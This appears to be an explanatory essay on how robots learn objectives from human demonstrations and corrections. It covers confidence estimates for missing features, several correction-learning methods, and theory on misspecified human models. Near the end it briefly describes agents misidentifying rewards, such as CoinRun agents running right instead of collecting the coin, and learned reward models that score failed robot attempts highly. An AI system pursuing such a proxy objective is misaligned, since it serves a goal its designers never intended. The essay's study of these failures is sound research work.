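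Merker and colleagues therefore use just two values, one high and one low, which they tune on simulated feedback. They choose which features get the low value based on how much each feature varies across demonstrations. In their study with 12 people and a real Franka arm, the robot asked for demonstrations either with or without an explanation of what it was unsure about. The explanation always named the correct feature, so the study tested the explanations but not how well the robot detects such features. The follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), takes the detected features as given, so any detection errors carry over into what the robot learns next. Both papers concern features that the robot already has but that people demonstrated poorly.

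*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for learning a belief over rewards and points out that most current Bayesian methods require the designer to specify β. To test the effect of a wrong choice, the researchers simulated demonstrators that ranged from random to optimal in small grid worlds. They trained the method on each demonstrator with each of four values of β and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. They leave inferring β from the demonstrations to future work.

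## Estimating confidence from a physical correction

After a push, the robot doesn't have time for the calculation it could run after a demonstration, which used 171 pairs of θ and β and 1,500 sampled trajectories. Bobu and colleagues judged that a grid of hypotheses would be too slow even with a few features, so they split the calculation in two. The robot first estimates β from the push, without trying out any weights, and then uses that estimate to decide how much to change its weights.

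The first step uses the fact that pushing takes effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will press it down. If they push it mostly sideways and it drops a little, a much lighter push would have lowered it just as far, so they were probably trying to do something else. The robot can work this out without knowing what that was.

### The cheapest push with the same effect

In the Boltzmann model for a push, the person's cost has two parts:

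θ·Φ_D + λ‖u‖²

As before, Φ_D contains the features of the deformed trajectory, and the second term penalizes the person's effort, with weight λ. Here u contains only the torques at the moment of the push, and ‖u‖² is the sum of their squares.

Bobu and colleagues then make an assumption about how people decide. They suppose that the person first chooses the features the trajectory should have and then looks for a push that produces them. The robot therefore only has to compare the real push with other pushes that would have produced the same features. The term θ·Φ_D is the same for all of these, so it cancels, and the weights disappear from the formula:

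P(u | Φ_D, β) = exp(−βλ‖u‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖ū‖²) dū

The integral covers every push ū that would have produced Φ_D. It is still too hard to compute exactly, so Bobu and colleagues approximate it. They first extend the integral to all pushes, heavily penalizing those that produce different features. They then apply the Laplace approximation, as Zurek and colleagues did, replacing the function inside the integral with a bell curve centered on its highest point.

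Here the highest point is u*, the push with the smallest ‖u*‖² that produces the same features as the real one. Raising β makes the bell curve narrower in each of k directions, where k is again the number of joint torques. The width in each direction is proportional to 1/√β, so the result is

P(u | Φ_D, β) ∝ β^(k/2) · exp(−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The first factor grows with β. The second shrinks with β, and it shrinks faster the more effort the person wasted. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope in β to zero gives k/(2β) = λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²), so the value of β that fits the push best is

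β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

If the person pushed almost as efficiently as possible, the difference in the denominator is small and β̂ is high. If a much lighter push would have had the same effect on the features, β̂ is low. A perfectly efficient push makes the denominator zero, so a system needs a cap or a prior on β to keep the estimate finite.

(Readers who compare the two papers will find that Bobu and colleagues printed the effort terms with the opposite sign in 2018, which would make strenuous pushes more likely than gentle ones. Their 2018 formula for β̂ is otherwise the same, but without λ.)

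The robot finds u* with standard software for constrained optimisation. The software can return a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess. Bobu and colleagues got reasonable results by starting from a guess that does not produce the required features, such as no push.

### The part of a push that no feature registers

For a small push, each feature changes roughly in proportion to the torques, so we can write the changes as ΔΦ = Gu. Each row of the matrix G lists how strongly one feature responds to each torque. Writing the changes this way lets us see what β̂ measures.

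Any push can be split into two perpendicular parts. One is a combination of the rows of G, and it produces all of the feature change. The other is perpendicular to every row, so no feature responds to it. The cheapest push with the same effect keeps the first part and drops the second. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² = ‖u − u*‖²

The wasted effort is therefore the squared length of the part of the push that changes none of the robot's features. In the earlier example, where height was the only feature, that part was the sideways movement, which the ordinary update ignored. The robot now uses it as evidence that the person wanted something else.

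That example had only two directions, sideways and vertical, so k is 2. With λ = 1, β̂ is simply one divided by the wasted effort:

| Push | Cheapest push with the same change in height | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −3) | (0, −3) | 0.09 | 11 |
| (3, −1) | (0, −1) | 9 | 0.11 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | (0, −0.1) | 0.09 | 11 |

In the first push, someone presses the cup down a little carelessly, and in the second, someone moves it away from their body. Both pushes lower the cup, but the estimates differ by a factor of 100.

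The third push has the same direction as the second but a tenth of its strength. It gets the same β̂ as the careful downward push because the formula measures how much effort was wasted, not what share of the push was wasted. A gentle push in the wrong direction can therefore look well explained. One such push lowers the cup by only 0.1, so it does little harm, but ten would lower it by a full unit.

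The test also works only if some directions of pushing change none of the features. Suppose the robot in the example also has a laptop feature, and the laptop is to one side of the arm, so that sideways movement changes this feature. Every direction of pushing now changes at least one of the two features. The only push that produces the same features as (3, −1) is (3, −1) itself, so u* = u and the wasted effort is zero. The same is true of every other push, whatever the person wanted, so a test on all the features together can never give a low β̂. An arm with seven joints and three features has at least four independent directions that change no feature, but it would have none with seven features that respond to different combinations of torques.

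#### A separate estimate for each feature

In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues estimated β̂ separately for each feature, because people tend to change more than one by accident when correcting a robot. For each feature, the robot looks for the push that would have changed that feature by the same amount with the least effort, regardless of how it would have changed the others. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of features, and the robot can do the calculations in parallel.

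Suppose the robot has features for height and closeness to the person, and the person pushes by (3, −1). The smallest push that changes height by the same amount is (0, −1), so the wasted effort is 9 and β̂ is 0.11. For closeness, the smallest push is (3, 0), so the wasted effort is 1 and β̂ is 1. The robot therefore has more reason to learn about closeness than about height, as the person intended. If the robot had tested both features together, it would have found no wasted effort and treated the accidental drop as deliberate.

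Separate estimates also let the test give low values even when the features respond to every direction. However, they cause a problem when a person wants to correct two things at once. If someone deliberately pushes by (3, −3), the wasted effort is 9 for each feature, so β̂ is 0.11 for both, even though the robot has exactly the features it needs.

### Turning the estimate into a smaller step

A β̂ of 0.11 means little by itself, so the robot compares it with examples. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if some choice of weights explains the push well and 0 if none does. They collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew the value of E for each push. They then fitted two chi-squared distributions to the estimates for each feature, one for explained pushes and one for unexplained ones. (A chi-squared distribution covers only positive numbers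 and can have a long tail of high values.)

When a new push arrives, the robot applies Bayes' rule:

P(E | β̂) ∝ P(β̂ | E) · P(E)

E = 1 and E = 0 start with equal probabilities. If a β̂ of 0.11 is nine times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, the probability that this push is explained is 10%.

The robot then has two accounts of how the features came to change. If the push is explained, the new features should have a low cost under the person's weights, as the ordinary update assumes. If it is unexplained, the robot uses the Gaussian model of accidental changes described earlier. Combining the two accounts with the usual Gaussian prior on the weights gives

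θ′ = θ − α · s · (Φ_D − Φ_R), where s = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) · exp(−θ′·(Φ_D − Φ_R))

Γ₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) · (ν/π)^(d/2) · exp(−ν‖Φ_D − Φ_R‖²)

Here d is the number of features, and a higher ν means that accidental changes tend to be smaller. (Section 3 used the 2018 notation, in which this constant is also called λ.) The scale s is the probability that the push is explained, given β̂ and the feature change. If the robot is certain that the push is explained, s is 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary update. If it is certain that the push is unexplained, s is 0 and the weights don't change. Since θ′ appears on both sides of the equation, the robot has to solve it numerically.

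The formula uses a single β̂. If each feature has its own estimate, each weight presumably gets its own s, so one push can change the weight on closeness a lot and the weight on height only a little.

Ideally, the robot would do all this 60 times a second, but planning a new trajectory takes longer, and the robot ignores further torque readings until it has finished. According to Bobu and colleagues, the person starts to push, feels the arm change course a moment later, and lets go.

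#### Choosing λ and ν

Doubling λ halves every β̂, including those in the recorded examples, so a new push still falls in the same place relative to them. The exact value of λ is therefore not very important, provided the designer uses the same value for the examples and the running robot, and refits the distributions after changing it.

The choice of ν matters more. Take the push (3, −1) again, which changes the height feature by −1, and suppose that it has a 10% probability of being explained. Start from a weight of 0 with α = 1, so that the ordinary update would raise the weight to 1:

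| ν | New weight on height |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.97 |

A very small ν spreads the probability of accidental changes over such a wide range that any particular change is improbable. A large ν makes only tiny accidental changes likely, so a change as big as this one is also improbable. In both cases, the robot infers that the push was probably deliberate and learns almost as much as before. Bobu and colleagues therefore warn that ν must be neither too high nor too low.

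In this example, a ν of 0.5 reduces the step most, but the weight still rises by 0.41 for a push that was 90% likely to be unexplained based on β̂ alone. If the recorded examples had put the probability of an explained push at 1% instead of 10%, the weight would rise by only 0.04. How well the method protects the robot therefore depends on the formula, the scale of the features, and how clearly β̂ separates the two kinds of push in the examples.

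Bobu and colleagues recommend setting ν by checking the update on the recorded pushes. The weights should barely change after unexplained pushes and change appropriately after explained ones. They had no automatic way to do this. The designer also has to think of some omissions in advance, as with the threshold ε for demonstrations.

### What β̂ looked like for recorded pushes

Bobu and colleagues tested the method in two studies, one with recorded pushes and one with a robot that learned while people corrected it. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same test statistics for both, the same mix of participants in the second, and even the same video. The two papers therefore provide one set of evidence about corrections, not two. (The demonstration study in the previous section was new in 2020.)

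The first study had 12 participants and used the seven-jointed JACO arm. The arm followed a fixed path while holding a cup, and participants intervened once per run to correct its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been with different subsets of the features in the robot's model. The same push could therefore be explained in one calculation and unexplained in another, which let the researchers separate the effect of a missing feature from differences between people's pushes.

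β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplained pushes it was close to zero, while explained pushes had a higher average and a much wider range. Bobu and colleagues attribute this range to differences in how well people made their corrections.

The small p-value shows that the averages differ, but not how often the robot would judge a single push correctly. The F-value implies that whether a push was explained accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂, excluding variation due to other factors in the analysis. This may understate the separation, since β̂ has no upper limit and a few very efficient pushes can dominate the variation. Still, the wide range for explained pushes means that some could also have low values, and the papers give no error rates.

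The recordings also showed that even when people were correcting something the robot had no feature for, the features it did have changed noticeably. A robot using the ordinary update would have wrongly learned from those changes.

### What changed when the robot used it

The second study also had 12 participants, none of whom had used this robot before. Ten had a technical background. They corrected the arm in four tasks, which combined two faults with two versions of the robot's features:

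| | Robot has the relevant feature | Feature is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cup too high above the table | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| Cup held at the wrong angle | Task 3 | Task 4 |

Each person did every task with both the ordinary update, which keeps β fixed, and the scaled update. They used the two methods in random order, without knowing how either worked. Before each task, they watched the robot's faulty trajectory and then the one they should teach it, so everyone was teaching the same objective. They had one practice round and two recorded rounds with each method. In tasks 2 and 4, the researchers also asked them to correct any other unwanted changes the robot made.

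The study measured regret as the difference between the features of the ideal trajectory and those of the robot's actual trajectory, whereas the regret used earlier was a difference in true cost. It also measured the total distance that the weights moved during learning. In the earlier example with four pushes, the weights rise to 3 and return to 0, so they move a total distance of 6.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature present |
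|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with the scaled update (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with the scaled update (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The scaled update reduced unintended learning when the feature was missing, and there was no sign that it performed worse when the feature was present. But a p-value of 0.9991 does not prove that the two methods performed equally well in tasks 1 and 3, because a study with 12 participants could have missed a small difference. To show that the scaled update is no worse, the researchers would have had to choose the largest acceptable drop in performance in advance and rule out anything bigger.

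Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, because a robot with a smaller fixed step size would also have changed its weights less in tasks 2 and 4. The study found no clear loss in tasks 1 and 3, which is some evidence against this explanation, since a smaller step should have slowed learning there. Testing such a robot would have settled the question.

The missing features, height and cup angle, were also among those that people had corrected in the first study, which supplied the distributions for P(β̂ | E). The second study therefore shows that the method works for omissions like those in the examples, but not how well it works for an omission that the designer never thought of.

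In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the scaled update. The questions covered, for example, whether they had to undo their own corrections and whether the robot had changed parts of the task that were already right. The paper reports F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046. That F-value would give a p of about 0.02 instead, but the difference is significant either way. The paper does not report this result separately for the tasks with a missing feature, where the researchers had expected the improvement.

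Participants did not think the robot completed or understood the task better. This makes sense for tasks 2 and 4, where neither robot could represent what participants wanted. The scaled update could stop the robot from learning to carry the cup at the wrong height, but the robot still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright.

### Later methods for learning from corrections

Several later methods also learn from people's corrections during a task, but most address clumsy or ambiguous input and still assume the robot has the right features.

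The closest comparison comes from Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, who tested their own method against the scaled update. They start from the condition for an update to help at all. If θ_H is the true weight vector and the robot changes its estimate by αg, the estimate gets closer to θ_H when

α‖g‖² < 2(θ_H − θ)·g

As in the earlier argument about the ordinary update, the step must point partly towards θ_H without overshooting it. StROL adds a correction to the ordinary step so that more pushes produce steps that meet this condition. A neural network calculates the correction. It is trained on simulated people whose true weights come from a prior and whose pushes are noisy versions of perfect ones. The correction can't be larger than the ordinary step, so the network can't completely override what the person does.

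In one study, 12 people taught a Franka arm to carry a cup around a table with a plate and a pitcher. They spent less time correcting the robot with StROL than with either the scaled update or the rule that updates one feature at a time, and regret was lower. With the other two methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections, while regret was still high.

The robot's three or four features covered everything that participants had to teach, so this result does not mean that StROL handles missing features better. The difficulty came from imprecise pushes and unexpected weights, not from the missing features that the scaled update was designed to handle. The comparison does show a drawback of the scaled update. As Mehta and colleagues point out, a robot that learns only from nearly optimal pushes may learn nothing from a very noisy person. This drawback was hardly visible in the 2018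 and 2020 data, which showed no clear loss when the feature was present.

StROL cannot represent a preference that lies outside the features, because its condition for a helpful step assumes a true θ_H that the robot could reach. Without such a θ_H, the training guarantees nothing, and the trained correction may pull the robot towards weights that the designer expected but the person doesn't want. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a future version could estimate how close to optimal the person is and rely more on the trained correction when the person seems less capable. If a feature is missing, this could make matters worse, because the robot would rate a sensible push as poor and rely more on the designer's expectations when they were least useful.

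*QuickLAP* (2025) combines physical corrections with spoken or written language, so people can also explain why they intervened. This could help when one push changes several known features. However, the reward is still a weighted sum of given features, so if someone says "keep it away from me" and no feature measures that distance, the robot has no weight to adjust.

Wang also uses when people choose to intervene. The data are 876 corrections from 120 people, many more than in the studies above. From these corrections, the method learns a nonlinear function that rates the robot's behaviour, using comparisons such as "the corrected movement is better than the planned one". The method therefore does not assume that preferences are a weighted sum. But the function still takes a fixed set of features as input, and the method does not estimate whether those features are sufficient.

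One method does include a test for misspecification. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a robot learns a safety limit, which it represents as a weighted sum of features. It uses the direction of each correction but not the force. The robot starts with a region of possible weights, set by an upper and a lower bound on each weight. It plans with weights from the middle of the remaining region, and each correction rules out part of that region. With r weights, every correction removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume.

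If the box contains weights that the person would accept, the robot finds some after a limited number of corrections. If the box contains none, Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the box. The robot therefore reports misspecification if its final estimate is very close to an edge. In a pendulum simulation, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the box only allowed values up to 0.8. The estimate moved towards the edge, and learning stopped after seven corrections.

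In that simulation, the features were right but the box was too small, so a designer could fix the problem by enlarging the box. The proof covers the same situation, because it assumes that some weights outside the box agree with all the corrections. If a feature is missing, there may be no weights anywhere that agree with all of them. Suppose the person keeps pushing the cup away from their body, and their hand slips down on one push and up on the next. The first correction rules out the lower weights on height and the second rules out the higher ones, so the region can shrink to a point in the middle of the box, and the robot would then report that it had learned successfully.

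## When the confidence estimate misleads

The robot uses β to judge whether its hypotheses include the objective the person wants, but β only measures how well those hypotheses explain what the person did. With false confidence, β is high even though the objective is missing, so the robot learns the wrong thing without detecting the problem. A false alarm occurs when the objective is present but β is low, and the robot discounts input it could have learned from. Raising the threshold ε reduces false confidence but causes more false alarms, so a designer can't eliminate both by adjusting it.

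### False confidence

A robot can mistake a missing feature for one it knows, as it did in the demonstration study when it mistook distance from the person's body for the laptop feature. It could not have detected the mistake from the paths it misread, because someone who did care about the laptop might have moved the arm in the same way.

False confidence can also come from a hypothesis space so rich that every input fits some hypothesis in it. Suppose a designer adds, for every trajectory on the robot's list, the hypothesis that the person wants exactly that trajectory, with a cost of 0 for it and 1 for all the others. Whatever the person demonstrates, one hypothesis now explains it perfectly, and β goes to the top of its range. The robot can copy the path in this room, but it hasn't learned what to do when the person moves to another chair.

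Repeated demonstrations in the same room can't reveal a misfit if the robot's hypotheses can assign any cost to any trajectory. Suppose someone takes three routes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With β at 1, costs of 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 reproduce those percentages exactly, because each cost is minus the natural logarithm of the route's probability. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a policy gives every action some probability, the Boltzmann model predicts that policy for some reward. A robot with an unrestricted space of rewards would therefore fit the percentages equally well whether they came from a preference, a habit or a stiff shoulder.

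Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. In an expressive space, some wrong hypothesis will often explain a single input fairly well, and the robot will treat the remaining misfit as slight noise. (The effort test for pushes has a similar weakness, since it finds no wasted effort once the features respond to every direction of pushing.)

### False alarms

β falls both when a person is clumsy and when a careful person's idea of a good path differs from the robot's, as with the people who lowered the cup to the table gradually. The robot's model of how people choose can also be wrong in more specific ways.

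One possible fault is that the robot's list of alternatives differs from the options the person really had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) found that some kinds of mismatch neither help nor harm on average, but others can be catastrophic.

The earlier example with three trajectories shows how a mismatch between the robot's list and the person's actual options can cause a false alarm. Suppose the person cares about the table but can't reach far enough from their chair to hug it. They can demonstrate only the other two trajectories, which have costs of 0.6 and 1, so they choose the one with a cost of 0.6. If the robot listed only those two, this choice would have a probability of 88% at β = 5 and 50% at β = 0, which favours the higher β. But the robot's list also includes the table-hugging trajectory, so it calculates probabilities of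 4.7% and 33% and concludes that the person is probably moving at random. The person did as well as they could, and more demonstrations from the same chair would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

Options that the person would never consider cause the opposite error. They make a poor choice look good, as the 57 absurd trajectories did.

A wrong model of the person can also lead the robot to a wrong objective without any warning. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a short-sighted person in a grid world with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, sees only the reward at the bottom and goes there. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model infers that the reward at the bottom can't be much smaller than the one at the top. Chan and colleagues simulated several kinds of irrationality and compared a robot that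 had the correct model of the person with one that always assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. Some kinds of irrationality even helped the robot when it had the correct model.

### Wrong objective or wrong model of the person?

Bobu and colleagues concede that when β is low, their method can't tell whether the hypothesis space or the Boltzmann model is wrong. A better method might be able to, unless the data lack the information needed to distinguish the two.

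Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this in a very general setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover R. To make this as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching for longer would add nothing.

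They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner would produce that policy when given that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. A related theorem from Everitt and colleagues shows that whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, under some reward its regret would be at least half the worst possible.

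The usual way out is to prefer simple explanations, and the main part of the paper shows why this doesn't work. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so the policy's own length is roughly a lower limit. Three useless explanations come close to it:

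- The person wants nothing, and their planner always produces this policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and they maximise it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do, and they minimise their reward.

The sign of the reward is also ambiguous. If a planner p and a reward R fit a person's behavior, so do the opposite reward, −R, and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This second pair is about as simple as the first, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who skilfully keeps hot coffee off their lap from one who wants it there and always fails.

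These proofs assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A sensible explanation would have to specify the exact size of every human bias, for example, and people disagree about which behaviour is rational. The conclusion about signs does not depend on the conjecture.

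The robot arm has one kind of planner, the Boltzmann model, and a short list of objectives. The theorem allows the robot to notice that this combination fits badly, but implies that behaviour alone can't determine which part to replace. Someone who always steers the cup wide of their body may want it kept away, or may care only about the table and find the heavy arm awkward to move at close range. A planner can include that awkwardness in every room and for every task, so the two explanations can predict exactly the same demonstrations. The robot should stay away from the person if the first explanation is right, but keep close to the table if the second is.

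So a robot that assumes nothing about people can't resolve this confusion, even in principle. It can go further with what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about what someone else wants and where they went wrong.

One such assumption would be that people handle the arm the same way whether they are pursuing their own goal or one a researcher gave them. The researcher could then tell someone to care only about the table. If they still steer wide of their body, awkwardness is the better explanation. The recorded pushes that Bobu and colleagues used for calibration depend on a similar assumption. Learning a complete model of the person this way is harder. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and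 Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the reward and the model of the person in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

### How much damage a wrong model of the person does

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the objective the robot learns. The results below assume that the robot can represent the true reward and that only its model of the person is wrong.

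#### Exact conditions

Skalse and Abate (2022) assume that the robot has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the person's policy under its own model. They call the model robust to a type of behaviour if any reward the robot finds this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies, or if they rank all policies in the same order.

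If only the best policies matter, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person has some chance of taking each action and the best actions are the most likely ones in every situation. This is a good argument for using it instead of a model of perfectly optimal behaviour, which tolerates no error at all. The second condition fails, though, when a person usually takes an action that is second best under the true reward, such as lowering a cup gradually when the feature favours an immediate drop.

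If the whole ranking matters, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, which the robot can offset by scaling the reward. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weights, which prevents this scaling, so the result doesn't apply directly to their robot.

#### Small errors with large effects

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate prove that if the robot assumes the wrong discount rate (how much less the person values later rewards), however small the error, it can learn a reward whose ranking of policies is no closer to the true reward's ranking than an unrelated reward's would be. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

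They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a nearly opposite reward. This holds for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. For example, two people might hardly care which of two routes a robot uses, but lean in opposite directions. If the routes' rewards differ by 0.01 for each person and β is 1, one person takes the left route 50.25% of the time and the other 49.75%. Their rankings are opposite, but a tiny error in the observed percentages would be enough to reverse the inferred ranking.

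These are worst cases. The theorem about small changes in behaviour requires a space that contains every reward of a given size, including rewards that are almost the same everywhere. Skalse and Abate accept that a smaller space might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that it would have to contain the true reward. A designer who uses a short list of features limits how far a small error in the model of the person can mislead the robot, but is also more likely to leave out the objective the person wants.

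#### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that a small error in the robot's model of a person can cause a large error in the reward it infers. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot's model predicts, in every situation and for every reward. Yet the robot's estimate of this person's reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

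The construction changes the person's behaviour only in a very narrow range around the actions the robot happened to observe. In one example, certain rewards make those exact actions a billion times more likely than the model predicts. The range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but it contains all of the robot's data. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

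They then give conditions under which the damage stays in proportion to the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

Here the error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real and predicted behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the weights move away from the values that best fit an action, the logarithm of the action's probability must fall at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature c.

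When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the curvature under the robot's model is β² times the variance of whichever combination of features varies least across trajectories. If two features always rise and fall together by the same amount, their difference doesn't vary, so c is zero and the bound doesn't limit the error. The bound is therefore useful only when the robot's features vary separately across the available trajectories. The person's real behaviour must also meet the condition, which is much harder to check.

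Hong and colleagues tested the relationship in three grid worlds and in a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, were short-sighted or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the robot's model of the person went with small errors in the reward it inferred. To test this with human data, the researchers trained a policy to imitate ten people playing the landing game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of the reward improved as the researchers shifted its model of the player from near-perfect play towards this policy.

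In all these tests, the robot had to learn just one number, such as the value of reaching the goal or the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. They also object that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which strong log-concavity fails, and they warn against relying on the bound without checking its conditions.

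The two groups' theorems are compatible because one group's cover large spaces of rewards and the other's cover cases where the data determine the reward. A robot with three well-separated features is closer to the second case, so better models of people should help it. But neither group's theorems cover a robot that also lacks a feature, since both assume that the robot can represent the true reward.

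### Moving the laptop

Bobu and colleagues respond to the problem of false confidence by arguing that a wrong hypothesis may explain one demonstration but is less likely to explain many different ones. With enough varied data, β should eventually fall.

To see how this works, suppose that a robot can take a left, middle or right route to the table. The person sits on the left and wants the cup kept away from their body, so they always demonstrate the right route. In the first room, the laptop is also on the left. In the second, it is on the right. The robot has only a laptop hypothesis and a table hypothesis:

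| Cost | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person wants, both rooms | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Laptop hypothesis, first room | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Laptop hypothesis, second room | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Table hypothesis, both rooms | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

As before, β can be 0 or 5, and all four pairs of hypothesis and β start with equal probability. In the first room, the laptop hypothesis matches the person's wish exactly, so under that hypothesis each demonstration multiplies the odds of β = 5 over β = 0 by about 2.8. In the second room, the person takes the worst route for the laptop, and each demonstration divides those odds by about 54. The table hypothesis fits badly in both rooms.

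| Demonstrations so far | Odds of β = 5 to β = 0, laptop hypothesis | Belief in the laptop hypothesis | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in the first room | 159 to 1 | 99.4% | No |
| One more, in the second room | 2.9 to 1 | 80% | No |
| Another in the second room | 1 to 18 | 51% | Yes |

Two demonstrations in the second room are enough to overturn what the robot concluded from five in the first. After 20 in the first room, it would have needed six in the second, so giving many demonstrations in one layout makes the robot slower to discover its mistake.

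The robot could avoid this delay by estimating β separately for each room. That would also help it tell a missing feature from a clumsy person. Someone who cares about the laptop but handles the arm badly should make mistakes in both rooms, giving a middling β in each. In this example, the laptop hypothesis fits perfectly in one room and as badly as possible in the other.

#### When varied data does not help

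The correlation may hold in every room the robot sees. People usually sit in front of their own laptops, so avoiding the laptop would also keep the cup away from the laptop's owner. This does no harm until someone leaves the laptop on a shelf, away from its owner. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known case from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level. Agents trained on the game could learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

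A richer hypothesis space can also fit the demonstrations from the new room. Suppose the robot also considers the hypothesis that the person wants the cup kept to the right. The costs under this hypothesis are 1, 0.5 and 0 in both rooms, so it fits all seven demonstrations perfectly, and β = 5 ends up about 1,200 times as probable as β = 0. The robot detects no problem, and the mistake becomes apparent only when the person sits on the other side. The robot needs a third layout to rule out this hypothesis, and may need many more if its space contains more hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues accept that expressive spaces need much more data, and more varied data, both to learn an objective and to detect that it is missing.

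Varied data can't always distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong model of the person either. Suppose the person does care about the laptop but can't see it from their chair in the second room. They would give the same seven demonstrations. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that combining several environments makes a reward less ambiguous, but the proof assumes a known model of how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that when this model is unknown, observing the person in many tasks doesn't necessarily help.

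### Neural-network objectives

A neural network can compute a cost from camera images or from the positions of everything in the room, without handwritten features. If the images show the person, some setting of the network's weights penalises closeness to them, so the robot can now represent the objective that its three features left out. But training has to find that setting among all the others that fit the same data, which makes the problem underspecification rather than misspecification. β is then less useful as a warning, because a network that can represent the right objective can usually also represent a wrong one that explains the demonstrations. A network also can't learn about anything its input leaves out, as the earlier test with open and closed cups showed.

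Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how such mistakes arise when a robot learns a reward from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and an incomplete view of the situation could all make the problem worse. Optimising behaviour for a wrongly learned reward led the robot into situations unlike its training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low. A planner can therefore break a correlation through its own behaviour, even if nobody moves the laptop.

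More recent reward models learn from large collections of robot videos or start from models trained on internet data. They take a video of a robot and a written instruction, and score how well the robot is doing at each moment. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three of them. ReWind learned from successful demonstrations and artificially spoiled copies of them. GVL prompts a general vision–language model, here GPT-5, to analyse and score the video. Dopamine is a vision–language model further trained to predict rewards.

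The test videos came from RoboArena, a project in which people run several robot policies on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues counted how often each reward model ranked two attempts in the same order as the person did. Guessing would give 0.5:

| Task | Share of pairs ranked as the person ranked them |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 0.72–0.77 |
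| Reorienting objects, pouring | low to mid 0.6s |
| Using tools | 0.52–0.62 |

In one video, the researchers' own robot was told to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while two of the models kept raising their scores. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successes. In such data, making progress and doing the task well nearly always occur together, as the person and the laptop did in the first room.

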